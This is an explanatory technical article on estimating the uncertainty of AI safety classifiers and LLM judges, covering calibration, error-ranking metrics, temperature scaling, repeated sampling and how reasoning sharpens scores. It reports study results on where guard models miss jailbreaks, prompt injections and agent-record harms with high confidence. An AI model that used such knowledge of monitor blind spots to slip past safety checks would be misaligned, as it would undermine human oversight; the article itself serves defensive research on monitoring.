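# Prediction spread as an uncertainty estimate for safety decisions: rewordings, ensembles and repeated samples

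## Why a safety classifier needs to know when it may be wrong

A safety classifier is a program that reads a piece of text and returns a verdict on it, usually "safe" or "unsafe". Social networks run these classifiers on posts and comments, and AI companies run them on users' prompts and chatbots' answers. Some are guard models, trained only to label prompts or responses as safe or unsafe. Others are judges, which are general-purpose language models given a policy and a post or conversation transcript, then asked for a verdict. Both kinds make mistakes, so an operator who acts on every verdict will sometimes act on a wrong one. The usual remedy is escalation, which means sending a case to a human instead of acting on the automated verdict. Humans can review only a small share of cases, so the operator needs to estimate which verdicts are most likely to be wrong.

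Prediction spread is one such estimate. It measures how much a system's verdicts or scores on one case vary when someone changes the input, the model or the random sample. A post that gets the same verdict ten times out of ten has no spread, while one that gets six verdicts of "unsafe" and four of "safe" has a lot. The method is appealing because it needs only more verdicts from the classifier. It is useful only if the verdicts that vary also tend to be wrong, and testing that requires careful definitions of "wrong" and "uncertain".

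### Many posts, few reviewers

According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), people produce hundreds of billions of items of content a quarter on Facebook and Instagram, and the company wrongly removed less than 0.1% of them. A rate of 0.1% would mean a hundred million wrongful removals for every hundred billion items. In March, Meta (2026) announced that more advanced AI systems would take on more enforcement work over the next few years, while people would keep the highest-risk decisions, such as appeals over disabled accounts. By June, the company aimed to have AI do more than 90% of the review work on some kinds of content by the end of the year, according to The News International's *Why Meta plans to replace 90% of content moderation with AI* (2026), which relayed a Financial Times report.

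*Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, November 2026) relayed the Guardian's interviews with Meta employees, who described "skeleton teams", some at half their former size, and frequent wrongful removals. Meta replied that its newest systems make 13% fewer mistakes than humans. Both accounts could be true, because a system can make fewer mistakes than people do while too few people remain to catch the ones it makes.

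In *Safety-Flag*, Hu (2026) used several small open-weight language models to judge a post in which someone wrote that coming out to their parents was very hard and also very freeing. Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B flagged it as unsafe, while Gemma-2-9B correctly let it through. Another post in the same collection argued, without using a slur, that disabled children should not be allowed in public schools, and OLMo-2-7B passed it as safe. A human reviewer would probably have corrected either mistake in seconds if something had marked the post for review.

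### From logit to verdict

A judge of this kind reads the instructions, the post and two options, say (A) flag and (B) do not flag. For each token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next, the model computes a number called a logit, which can be negative or positive and has no fixed scale. With two options, only the gap between their logits matters. If *z* is the logit of "flag" minus the logit of "do not flag", the probability that the model gives to "flag" is

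p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

A gap of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, a gap of 0.8 gives 0.69, and a gap of 3 gives 0.95. The decision threshold is the value of *p* at which the system starts to flag. With the same model, a post at 0.69 comes down if the threshold is 0.5 but stays up if it is 0.8.

The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless items that the system flags, and the miss rate is the share of harmful items that it lets through. Raising the threshold lowers the false-alarm rate and raises the miss rate, though one of them may stay the same, so the right setting depends on how bad each kind of error is.

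Current guard models miss harmful text at a much higher rate than they flag harmless text, at least on broad tests. In *CorrectGuard*, Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman (2026) tested three of them on 13 public datasets that mix harmless text with harmful requests, jailbreaks (prompts that try to get a model to break its safety rules) and prompt injections (instructions hidden in material that a model reads). Qwen3Guard-8B had a false-alarm rate of 7% and a miss rate of 46%, while GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B had rates of 6% and 49%. The datasets cover a wide range, and a guard would probably miss less on the kinds of harm its developers had in mind.

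Because harmful content is rare, most of a classifier's flags can be false alarms even when its false-alarm rate is low. *Measuring and Improving Model-Moderator Collaboration using Uncertainty Estimation* (Kivlichan, Lin and colleagues, 2021) used a collection of about two million comments from news sites, of which roughly 2.5% were toxic. On 10,000 such comments, a classifier with Qwen3Guard's error rates would miss 115 of the 250 toxic ones and flag about 680 of the 9,750 harmless ones, so about five in six flags would be false alarms. Overall accuracy is a poor guide here, because a program that passed every comment would be right 97.5% of the time.

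### Calibration and error ranking

With the threshold at 0.5, the model's confidence in its verdict is the larger of *p* and 1 − *p*. An operator might want either of two things from this number, or from any score used in its place.

One is calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies: of all the verdicts with a confidence near 0.9, about 90% should be right. The common measure is expected calibration error (ECE). To compute it, one sorts the verdicts into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and actual accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its size:

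ECE = Σ (n_j / N) × |accuracy_j − confidence_j|,

where bin *j* holds n_j of the N verdicts. If a fifth of all verdicts fall in a bin with an average confidence of 0.95, and only 80% of them are right, that bin adds 0.2 × 0.15 = 0.03 to the total. Zero is perfect.

The other is error ranking, which is how consistently the score ranks wrong verdicts as more uncertain than right ones, whatever its numerical scale. The usual measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. Applied to errors, it is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong verdict gets a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one, with ties counting as half. An AUROC of 1 means that every wrong verdict gets a higher uncertainty score than every right one, while random scores give an AUROC of 0.5 on average.

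*What Can We Learn From The Selective Prediction And Uncertainty Estimation Performance* (Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv, 2023) uses two imaginary stock-picking models to show that a model can do well on ECE and badly on AUROC, or the reverse. Model A is right 95% of the time and gives every prediction a confidence of 0.95. Its ECE is 0, but its AUROC is 0.5 because a constant score can't separate the wrong 5% of predictions from the rest. Model B is right only 40% of the time, with a confidence of 0.6 when it is right and 0.4 when it is wrong. Confidence is off by 0.4 in both groups, so its ECE is a poor 0.4. Its AUROC is 1, and discarding the predictions marked 0.4 removes every error.

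Calibration and ranking are only loosely related in real models, too. *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (2025) reports a generally low correlation between ECE and AUROC, in places close to zero. Kivlichan and colleagues found that the Brier score, a standard measure that mixes calibration with ranking, was a poor guide to how well a model and its human moderators did together. They attribute this to the moderators' queue using uncertainty only to order cases.

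The rule for escalating cases determines whether the uncertainty estimates must be accurate or only rank cases correctly. If reviewers can take 500 cases a day and always get the 500 most doubtful, only the ranking matters. A rule that escalates any verdict with more than a 5% chance of error needs accurate error probabilities.

Calibration is also much easier to repair than ranking. In temperature scaling, an engineer divides all logits by one constant fitted on labelled examples. Hu used this to cut the calibration error of six judges by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0 without changing any verdict or ranking. With two options, neither can change, because dividing every *z* by the same positive number preserves its sign and keeps the verdicts in the same order of confidence. (With many classes the order can shift, and Galil and colleagues saw ranking improve after temperature scaling on ImageNet,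 a large image-recognition benchmark.) For image classifiers, *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) likewise found that temperature scaling improved ECE without bringing selective performance any closer to the ideal, whereas combining several separately trained networks improved both. Repairing a bad ranking requires new information about which verdicts are wrong, which spread might provide.

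### Ten verdicts, two of them wrong

Suppose an automated judge rules on ten posts and gets two of them wrong, and the reviewers have time for two posts. The operator lets the judge act on its eight most confident verdicts and sends the other two posts to the reviewers. Coverage is the share of cases left to the judge, here 80%. Selective risk is the error rate among those cases.

If both errors rank last, the reviewers catch both and the selective risk is 0 out of 8. If one error ranks last and the other first, the reviewers catch one but miss the one the system was most confident about, so the selective risk is 1 out of 8, or 12.5%. Escalating two posts at random would leave the selective risk at 20% on average, the same as with no review.

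| Verdicts left to the machine | Coverage | Selective risk, both errors last | Selective risk, one error first and one last |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0 | 100% |
| 2 | 20% | 0 | 50% |
| 5 | 50% | 0 | 20% |
| 8 | 80% | 0 | 12.5% |
| 9 | 90% | 11.1% | 11.1% |
| 10 | 100% | 20% | 20% |

Kivlichan and colleagues give a formula for the combined accuracy of a classifier and its human reviewers, on the generous assumption that the reviewers are always right. Combined accuracy equals the classifier's own accuracy plus the share of cases reviewed times the fraction of those cases that the classifier got wrong. Suppose the classifier is right in 80% of cases and people review 20% of them. Combined accuracy is 0.8 + 0.2 × 1 = 1.0 if the classifier got every reviewed case wrong, and 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9 if it got half of them wrong.

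Reviewer capacity changes from week to week, so researchers often want one number for all levels of coverage. Geifman, Uziel and El-Yaniv (2018), in *Bias-Reduced Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Neural Classifiers*, proposed the area under the risk-coverage curve, or AURC: selective risk averaged over all levels of coverage, where lower is better. In the discrete form that *ShiftGuard* (2026) uses, with R_k as the selective risk among the *k* most confident verdicts,

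AURC = (R_1 + R_2 + … + R_N) / N.

For the ten posts, this gives 0.031 with both errors last and 0.303 with one of them first. A random order gives 0.20 on average. Tied scores need a rule, and *ShiftGuard* averages over random orders within each tied group. Spread scores often tie because five repeated yes-or-no answers can split only 5–0, 4–1 or 3–2.

The figure of 0.303 is odd because it is worse than the random order's 0.20, yet the same ranking beat random escalation at 80% coverage and its AUROC is exactly 0.5, equal to chance. The figure is high because an error in first place counts towards every R_k, and at small *k* there are few other verdicts to dilute it. Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, object to this extra weight on confident errors. Their alternative divides the number of errors among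 the accepted cases by the number of all cases, instead of by the number accepted, and it gives both this ranking and a random one 0.10. When they switched measures, the best three of 13 confidence scores changed on five of six image datasets. In one of their examples, the most confident "errors" were ambiguous or mislabelled images. Moderation labels are prone to the same problem because human raters often disagree on them.

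AURC also depends on how often the model is wrong. As *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026) points out, ranking predictions at random gives the model's overall error rate at every level of coverage, so an uninformative signal scores 0.05 on a model that errs 5% of the time and 0.40 on one that errs 40% of the time. Hu reports an AURC of 0.246 for OLMo-2-7B and 0.082 for Gemma-2-9B, a threefold gap, but OLMo also makes nearly twice as many errors. OLMo's AURC is 76% of its error rate, and Gemma's is 47%. Gemma's confidence still ranks errors better, though by a smaller margin than the raw figures suggest, while OLMo has the lower ECE.

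Geifman, Uziel and El-Yaniv tried to remove AURC's dependence on the error rate by subtracting the AURC of a perfect ranking. Galil and colleagues showed that some of the dependence remains. For two models with no ranking ability, one wrong 80% of the time and the other 20%, the corrected values are 0.318 and 0.178. It is sounder to compare signals within one model than across models, as *Chain-of-Thought Entropy as a Reliability Signal* (2026) does. Comparisons involving spread still need some care, because a majority vote over several rewordings or several models can overturn the original verdict, which changes the error rate as well as the ranking.

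### Four signals

Four signals can be used to rank verdicts by how likely they are to be wrong. Token confidence is the probability that a model gives to its chosen verdict word, computed from the logits in a single pass. Repeated sampling draws several random answers from the same model on the same input and measures how often they disagree. Rewording changes the phrasing of the text or the judge's instructions, but not the meaning, and measures how far the verdict moves. Disagreement among models is measured by giving the same case to several different judges or guards and counting how their verdicts split.

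Token confidence takes almost no extra computation, but it requires access to the logits, and Faulkner and colleagues note that commercial guards often return only the verdict. The other three methods can work from verdicts alone, but they require running a model several times for each post.

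## Confidence read from the verdict's token probability

The gap between a model's logits for "safe" and "unsafe" shows how close the model was to giving the other verdict. Token confidence converts that gap into a probability.

### From logits to a score

The operator starts by making sure that the next token will be a verdict. The prompt lists the allowed answers, and the operator can also write the opening of the answer, as Hu did, so that only an option letter fits next. The operator then reads the logits of the verdict tokens and ignores those of all other tokens. Some guards use "safe" and "unsafe" as their verdict words, others "yes" and "no". The next step is to renormalize, which means computing probabilities over the verdict tokens alone:

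p(unsafe) = e^(z_unsafe) / (e^(z_unsafe) + e^(z_safe)).

The confidence *c* is the larger of p(unsafe) and p(safe).

Suppose a model assigns probability 0.72 to "safe", 0.18 to "unsafe" and 0.10 to all other tokens, such as a capitalized "Safe" or the first word of a refusal. Renormalizing over the two verdicts gives 0.72 / 0.90 = 0.80 for "safe". This score leaves out the remaining 0.10, but a large remainder is worth logging because it suggests that the model was about to write something other than a verdict.

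Some researchers use entropy instead, which for two options is

H = −c ln c − (1 − c) ln(1 − c).

The entropy of a two-option verdict is 0.69 nats at a confidence *c* of 0.5 and falls towards 0 as *c* approaches 1. Its slope, ln((1 − *c*)/*c*), is negative for every *c* above 0.5, so a more confident verdict always has lower entropy. Confidence and entropy therefore rank any set of two-option verdicts identically and have the same AUROC and AURC. With three options the rankings can differ, since probabilities of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 have a higher maximum than 0.5, 0.5 and 0 but also a higher entropy (0.95 against 0.69).

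### Why the probabilities run high

Token confidence usually exceeds accuracy, partly because of how guards are trained. Training minimizes −ln p(correct label). An example the model already gets right with a logit gap of 3 has a loss of 0.049, and widening the gap to 6 cuts the loss to 0.0025. A model that classifies its whole training set correctly can therefore keep lowering its loss by widening the gaps. On new text, some of its verdicts are wrong, but the gaps stay wide.

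The same loss can also improve calibration, because the penalty for a wrong verdict with a gap of 6 is 6.0. Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues (2026), in *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs*, trained three small Qwen3 models on 500 prompts from OpenAI Moderation, a public set of labelled prompts. On the remaining prompts, the untrained models had an ECE of 0.16 to 0.24. Supervised training with this loss lowered it to between 0.04 and 0.05. Reinforcement learning produced slightly more accurate models but left the ECE at 0.11 to 0.12. Its reward was 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one, so confident mistakes were penalized no more than low-confidence ones. The format may explain part of the difference, since the models trained with reinforcement learning wrote out their reasoning first, and a verdict word after reasoning mostly repeats the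 conclusion.

In *Safety Reconstructed*, Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026) point to another cause: a guard that learns only to predict a verdict word can come to rely on a few suspicious phrases. They fed prompts to guards a tenth at a time and recomputed the probability of "unsafe" at each step. The probability often jumped from low to nearly 1 when such a phrase appeared, even if the phrase was harmless in context.

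### One temperature for every verdict

Temperature scaling shrinks all the gaps by the same factor. With *z* as the logit gap and *T* as the temperature, the new confidence is

c = 1 / (1 + e^(−|z|/T)).

A *T* above 1 pulls confidence towards 0.5. An engineer chooses *T* on a set of labelled examples by minimizing the same loss as in training. Let *a* be 1 for a right verdict and 0 for a wrong one. Setting the derivative of the loss with respect to 1/T to zero gives

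Σ |z_i| × (a_i − c_i) = 0.

At the best temperature, average confidence equals average accuracy, with wide-gap verdicts given more weight in both averages. If every verdict had a gap of 6 and 85% of them were right, the raw confidence would be 0.998, and the best temperature, T = 3.46, would lower it to 0.85. Real gaps vary, and a single temperature can't fit every confidence bin, but it removes overconfidence that all the verdicts share. Hu's best temperatures for six general-purpose judges ran from 2.7 to 9.0. At 9.0, the confidence of a verdict with a gap of 9 falls from 0.9999 to 0.73.

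The ranking stays the same because every gap shrinks by the same factor. In the example, a verdict with a gap of 3 drops from 0.95 to 0.70 and still ranks below the verdicts now at 0.85. If one of those higher-ranked verdicts is wrong, it is no closer to being sent to reviewers than before.

Contextual calibration, by contrast, subtracts a constant from every gap *z*. An engineer runs the guard on an input with no content, such as a single space, and divides each option's probability on real inputs by its probability on the empty one. This can change both verdicts and ranking. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024) found in *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* that the constant differs widely between guards. Llama-Guard2 gave a single space a 99% probability of being safe, while Aegis-Guard-Defensive gave it 29%. On users' prompts, the correction lowered average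 ECE for five of six guards, mostly by small amounts, but raised WildGuard's from 0.14 to 0.24. On chatbots' responses, it made seven of nine guards worse.

### What audits of guard models found

Liu and colleagues measured the calibration of nine open guard models on twelve benchmarks. Average ECE on prompts ranged from 0.14 for WildGuard to 0.29 for Llama-Guard, and on responses from 0.11 for MD-Judge to 0.28 for a guard built on Llama 2. ECE also varied widely across benchmarks. Llama-Guard's was 0.09 on OpenAI Moderation and 0.68 on the harmful requests in HarmBench, a benchmark for attacks on chatbots.

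The guards were worse calibrated on jailbreaks, with ECEs from 0.35 to 0.69 on HarmBench prompts rewritten by attack methods. WildGuard had the lowest ECE, and its F1, which combines misses and false alarms, was 0.93. If all the prompts were harmful, as HarmBench's ordinary ones are, that F1 means WildGuard caught about 87% of them. Overconfidence alone could then produce an ECE of at most 0.13, because confidence can't exceed 1. WildGuard must therefore also have been underconfident in many of its correct verdicts, which wastes reviewers' time but lets no harmful text through.

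Temperature scaling helped less in this audit than the theory might suggest, because the temperature was fitted on different data. Liu and colleagues fitted it on XSTest, a set of 450 prompts, 250 of which are safe but may look dangerous, and applied it to all the other datasets. For Llama-Guard on the public WildGuardMix prompts, this reduced ECE only from 0.29 to 0.26, while a temperature fitted on 100 WildGuardMix examples reduced it to 0.20. The XSTest temperature worsened the calibration of MD-Judge, which was not overconfident before scaling.

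Lek and colleagues compared 13 guards on seven datasets, including their own LLaDA-Guard. It hides parts of the text and computes how well it can reconstruct them, first assuming the text is unsafe, then assuming it is safe. The difference between the two log-probabilities replaces the logit gap, because LLaDA-Guard doesn't predict a verdict word. They report both ECE and negative log-likelihood (NLL), which is the average of −ln p(correct label) and penalizes confident mistakes heavily.

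| Guard | Average ECE | Average NLL |
|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-Guard 8B | 0.09 | 0.33 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 0.10 | 0.47 |
| WildGuard 7B | 0.11 | 0.48 |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 0.13 | 1.69 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 0.14 | 0.48 |
| Granite Guardian 2B | 0.26 | 0.63 |

Llama Guard 4 has a slightly lower ECE than Qwen3Guard but more than three times the NLL, which suggests that it makes some mistakes with near-total confidence. Lek and colleagues also measured the overconfident error rate, the share of all examples that a guard gets wrong with confidence above 0.9. Qwen3Guard's rate was substantially higher than LLaDA-Guard's. An operator who escalates only verdicts with confidence below 0.9 would miss these errors. However, the rate depends on how the confidence scores are scaled. A temperature of 3.46 would lower the confidence of a wrong verdict with a logit gap of 6 from 0.998 to 0.85, which would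 remove it from the count without making it any easier to distinguish from correct verdicts with similar confidence.

Guards do worst on kinds of input missing from their training. In *UniGuard*, Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) tested six public guards on records of AI agents using tools and on cases with a custom policy. Every guard had an ECE above 0.30 on at least one of three such benchmarks. The smallest Qwen3Guard had an ECE of 0.04 on OpenAI Moderation and 0.49 on the agent records, where it also missed most of the unsafe cases. For a guard they trained themselves, temperature scaling cut average ECE on the three benchmarks from 0.30 to 0.18. Adding a penalty for overconfidence during training cut it to 0.08.

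Each of these figures applies to a guard with particular settings. Lek and colleagues ran the same small Qwen3Guard in "strict" mode, which counts borderline content as unsafe. They report an ECE of 0.29 on OpenAI Moderation, more than six times the figure from Pham and colleagues, and the strict mode probably explains much of the gap.

### The case for token confidence, and its limits

Poor calibration matters little if the operator only needs to rank cases by token confidence. Reading the token probability takes almost no extra compute, and it uses the exact distribution over verdicts, which a few sampled verdicts can only approximate. If a model gives "safe" a probability of 0.95, five sampled answers will all be "safe" 77% of the time, and the case will then look the same as one with a probability of 0.999. The logits distinguish the two cases in a single pass. Any form of spread is worth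 its extra compute only if it ranks errors better than token confidence does.

The verdict's token probability depends on details unrelated to the content being judged. When Hu swapped the letters that stood for "flag" and "do not flag", two of four models switched between mostly over-flagging and mostly under-flagging on some benchmarks. Lek and colleagues paired each of 250 safe responses with a safe prompt and then with an unsafe one, and asked the guards to judge only the response. With the unsafe prompt, Qwen3Guard's average probability of "unsafe" rose by 0.39, and its share of "unsafe" verdicts rose by 42 percentage points.

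Token confidence also applies only to the wording the model received. *Guarding the Meaning* (2025) found that paraphrasing a text changed guard models' safety scores, and changed them more in smaller models. A confidence of 0.97 on a post doesn't show whether a paraphrase would get 0.96 or 0.55.

Often the operator can't get the verdict's token probability at all. Wang and Zhang (2026), in *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models*, note that many leading commercial models are available only through interfaces that hide the logits. According to OpenAI's *Create chat completion* reference page, the available settings differ by model, particularly for newer reasoning models. Developers have reported problems with the GPT-5 series on the company's forum. One, in *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, posted an error message that a request for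 token probabilities can return, "logprobs are not supported with reasoning models". Another, in *GPT-5.1/5.2*, wanted to use the probabilities as confidence scores for classification labels, but got them only with reasoning switched off and lost them again when requiring answers in a fixed data format. A third, in *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?*, had to stop using them after moving from GPT-4o-mini to GPT-5-mini. An escalation rule that depends on token probabilities can therefore stop working when the operator upgrades the model.

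### Asking the model for a number

The usual substitute is verbalized confidence, a figure included in the model's answer, such as "unsafe, confidence 8 out of 10". It needs no access to logits and adds only a few tokens. Wang and Zhang describe several versions. Researchers can prompt for reasoning first and a figure afterwards, or for several candidate answers with a probability for each, which is meant to curb overconfidence. With only two possible verdicts, the second version amounts to a single probability. Researchers can also convert phrases such as "I am not very sure" into scores, but they need labelled examples or another model to do so.

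The main weakness of stated confidence, as Wang and Zhang point out, is that it may reflect a style of speaking the model learned in training. It can also change with the wording of the request. The scale is coarse too, so if a judge answers "9" for 400 of 1,000 posts, a reviewer with time for only 50 of those has no basis for choosing among them. In Hu's comparison, stated confidence was better calibrated than raw token confidence for all six judges but worse at ranking their errors. This is a reason to prefer token confidence where the logits are available, because temperature scaling can correct its calibration, while no rescaling of stated confidence can improve its ranking.

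## Spread across repeated answers to the same input

An operator who can't read a model's logits can give the model the same post several times and count how often the verdicts agree. The verdicts can differ because a language model may pick each token at random, in proportion to its probability, instead of always choosing the most likely one. How much information this agreement adds beyond token confidence depends mostly on whether the model writes out its reasoning before the verdict.

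### Temperature and agreement

A setting called the temperature, by which the model divides its logits before picking a token, controls how random the choice is. Temperature scaling uses the same arithmetic, but here it changes which verdicts come out as well as their confidence. At a temperature of 1, the model samples from its own probabilities. At 0, it always takes the most likely token (greedy decoding), and repeated runs give the same answer apart from small numerical effects. A flag probability of 0.9 at temperature 1 becomes 0.99 at temperature 0.5 and 0.75 at temperature 2, so an agreement figure means little without knowing the temperature.

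The simplest measure is the agreement rate, the share of samples that match the most common answer:

A = n_max / N,

where n_max of the N samples give that answer. Eight matching verdicts out of ten make an agreement rate of 0.8.

The idea became popular as a way to get better answers. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, prompted models to write out their reasoning (a "chain of thought") before the answer. They sampled up to 40 chains for each question, ignored the reasoning, and kept the most common final answer:

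answer = the *a* that maximizes Σ 1(a_i = a),

where 1(a_i = a) is 1 if sample *i* ends in answer *a* and 0 otherwise. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, Google's PaLM-540B got 56.5% right with one greedy chain and 74.4% with the vote. In one problem, a cyclist on a 60-mile trip stops after 20 miles and again 15 miles before the end, and the question is how far apart the stops are. The greedy chain subtracted 20 from 60 and gave 40, while two sampled chains reached the correct 25 by different routes.

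Accuracy also rose with the agreement rate, so they proposed low agreement as a sign that the model may be wrong. They reasoned that correct chains tend to converge on one answer more than incorrect ones do. That argument is weaker for a safety verdict. Wrong answers to a maths problem can be many different numbers, but if the only options are "safe" and "unsafe", all the wrong chains give the same answer.

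### Grouping answers by meaning

Counting matches fails for free text, because "Paris" and "It's Paris" look like different answers. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, introduced semantic entropy to deal with this. Their method samples several answers and then groups those that mean the same thing. Two answers belong together if each implies the other in the context of the question, and a smaller language model trained to recognize implication makes that call. The last step adds up the probabilities within each group *c* and takes the entropy over groups:

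SE = −Σ p(c) ln p(c).

Suppose a model is asked for the capital of France and gives "Paris" a probability of 0.5, "It's Paris" 0.4 and "London" 0.1. The entropy over the three strings is 0.94. Merging the first two gives groups with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, which lowers the entropy to 0.33. If the second answer had been "Rome", nothing would merge and the entropy would stay at 0.94. Where probabilities are unavailable, the share of samples in each group can be used to estimate p(c).

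*Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) uses the method to detect confabulations, its term for wrong answers that are also arbitrary. These are only some of a model's false statements. The method can't detect an error that the model repeats in every sample, because the entropy is then zero.

Both methods are still in use. *Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning* (2025) describes majority voting as arguably the most common way to combine several outputs, including those of reasoning models. Wang and Zhang tested semantic entropy on three sets of open-ended questions with four models, including GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek-V3.2, drawing five samples at temperature 1. Its average AUROC was 0.76, second to last among eleven sampling methods, though all eleven fell between 0.76 and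 0.78. The best, SelfCheckGPT, measures how far the samples contradict the answer the model gave.

Combining sampling with stated confidence did better still. The confidence stated in a single answer had an average AUROC of 0.70 to 0.77, depending on the prompt. Grouping five sampled answers by meaning and averaging the stated confidence within each group raised this to between 0.79 and 0.83. These results are for factual questions, where answers can differ in many more ways than a moderation verdict can.

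When the labels are fixed, answers don't need to be grouped by meaning, so semantic entropy is just the ordinary entropy of the label counts. Shroff (2026), in *When AI Rewrites, Classifiers Relax*, sampled ten sentiment labels for each of 300 tweets and compared this entropy with one minus the agreement rate, finding AUROCs of 0.650 and 0.646 respectively. The test is weak because the tweets had no true sentiment labels, so a majority vote of model outputs served as the correct answer. With only two labels, the two scores always rank cases identically, as do entropy and token confidence.

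### Five samples of a one-word verdict

Suppose a judge returns only a verdict, with no reasoning, and gives "flag" a probability of 0.9. Each sample at temperature 1 is then a draw from a coin that lands on "flag" 90% of the time. The chance that five samples are unanimous is

0.9^5 + 0.1^5 = 0.59.

With only three possible splits, the agreement rate must be 1, 0.8 or 0.6:

| Flag probability | 5–0 | 4–1 | 3–2 |
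|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 95% | 5% | 0.1% |
| 0.9 | 59% | 33% | 8% |
| 0.7 | 17% | 39% | 44% |
| 0.5 | 6% | 31% | 63% |

The share of "flag" verdicts is an unbiased but noisy estimate of the token probability. Its standard error is √(p(1 − p)/N), which is 0.13 for five samples at a probability of 0.9. Reducing it to 0.01 would take 900 samples.

The agreement rate is also biased upward, because it counts whichever verdict is more common among the samples. When the model is evenly split between the two verdicts, five samples give an average agreement rate of 0.69.

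The noise also makes the ranking less reliable. Suppose the model flags one post with probability 0.9 and another with probability 0.7. Token confidence always ranks the second as more uncertain. With five samples per post, the spread gives the same ranking 63% of the time, a tie 26% of the time, and the wrong order 10% of the time. If the operator also acts on the majority verdict, the second post will go unflagged about one time in six, although the model is more likely to flag it than not.

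Repeatedly sampling a bare verdict therefore makes sense only when the interface hides the logits but lets the operator set the temperature to 1. More samples then give a finer scale, since ten verdicts can split six ways, from 10–0 to 5–5, but they can't measure any uncertainty beyond what is already in the token probability.

### Reasoning before the verdict

Reasoning breaks this equivalence. A judge that reasons first samples a chain *r*, then a verdict *y* that depends on both the post *x* and the chain. The probability of a verdict is a sum over every chain that the model might have written:

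P(y | x) = Σ_r P(r | x) × P(y | x, r).

A single run shows the last factor for only one reasoning chain. *PSRT* (2025) describes guard models in the same terms, with the reasoning as a latent (unobserved) variable that links the input to the "safe" or "unsafe" token.

Consider a post that could be a threat or a joke between friends. Suppose 60% of the model's possible chains settle on the joke and end with a 0.01 probability of "unsafe", while 40% settle on the threat and end with 0.99. The overall probability of "unsafe" is

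0.6 × 0.01 + 0.4 × 0.99 = 0.40.

The model's answers are split almost evenly, but the token confidence will be 0.99 whichever chain is sampled. In a sample of five chains, at least two would give different answers 91% of the time.

A standard identity shows how much one pass misses. With *p* as the overall probability of "unsafe" and p_r as its probability after chain *r*,

p(1 − p) = average of p_r(1 − p_r) + variance of p_r.

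The left side is the total variance of the verdict. On the right, the first term is the doubt that remains after the reasoning, and the second is the variation between chains. A single pass can reveal only the first. In the example the terms are 0.01 and 0.23, so about 96% of the variance lies between chains. An operator with access to the logits can average p_r over the sampled chains instead of counting verdicts. This removes the noise from the final draw, but it hardly helps when every p_r is close to 0 or 1.

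### How reasoning sharpens the scores

In *Reasoning's Razor*, Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2025) ran the most direct test in safety detection. They trained Llama-3-8B as a safety classifier and ran it on nine benchmarks of prompts and responses, with and without reasoning. In both settings, they took scores from the probabilities of "Safe" and "Unsafe" at the point where the verdict would come. After reasoning, most scores were below 0.1 or above 0.9, including those of wrong verdicts. Without reasoning, many more were between 0.3 and 0.7.

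They then set the threshold so that at most 1% of harmless texts would set off a false alarm. The classifier caught 40.0% of harmful texts without reasoning but only 13.8% with it, even though reasoning generally raised accuracy at the ordinary threshold of 0.5. QwQ-32B, a model built to reason, showed the same pattern without any safety training, catching 30.6% with its reasoning off and 16.8% with it on. Stated confidence did worse than the token score in both modes, at 10.0% and 15.5%. With reasoning off, stated confidence caught nothing on five of the nine benchmarks.

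Extreme scores alone can't explain the loss. Na (2026) points out in *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* that recall at a fixed false-alarm rate depends only on the order of the scores, so pushing them all outwards without reordering them wouldn't change it. Recall falls when harmless texts get some of the highest scores. If 2% of harmless texts score above 0.999, a threshold that allows a 1% false-alarm rate must be higher than 0.999, and harmful texts that score 0.99 fall below it.

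Chegini and colleagues tracked how the verdict changed during reasoning by cutting the reasoning off after each token and measuring the probability of "unsafe" at that point. For one harmless input, the probability rose from 9% to 99%. Averaged over all false alarms, it climbed steadily as the reasoning went on. Some of that climb is expected, because a false alarm is by definition a harmless text that ended above 50%, but this doesn't explain why the averages came so close to 100%.

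Judges that give scores instead of verdicts show the same narrowing. In *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025) had models rate chatbot responses from 1 to 9 and recorded the probability of each possible score. They measured the standard deviation of these distributions, on a scale from 0 to 1, on RewardBench, a set of response pairs in which the better response is known. Having the model write a short explanation before the score reduced the standard deviation from 0.103 to 0.039 for GPT-4o and from 0.101 to 0.060 for Llama-3.1-8B. They attribute the drop to the model committing to one line of reasoning, which erases its initial uncertainty.

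The lost spread had been useful for picking the better response in each pair. Probability-weighted average scores, which reflect the spread, did better than the most likely scores in 92 of 120 comparisons. When Llama gave its score without an explanation, accuracy rose from 72.7% to 79.3% with the averages, but only from 69.6% to 72.2% with the most likely scores. On the safety questions alone, removing the explanation raised accuracy with the averages by nearly eight points for Llama but lowered it by half a point for GPT-4o. Reasoning helped small models when they had to choose directly between two responses, so removing it isn't always an improvement. All these figures come from one greedy chain per judgment, so they don't measure variation between chains.

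### Sampling several chains

Sampling more chains can recover some of the accuracy lost by using a single chain. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) tested this on e-SNLI, a task closer to moderation than maths is, in which a model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. PaLM-540B was right 85.8% of the time without reasoning, 81.0% with one greedy chain and 88.4% with a vote over sampled chains.

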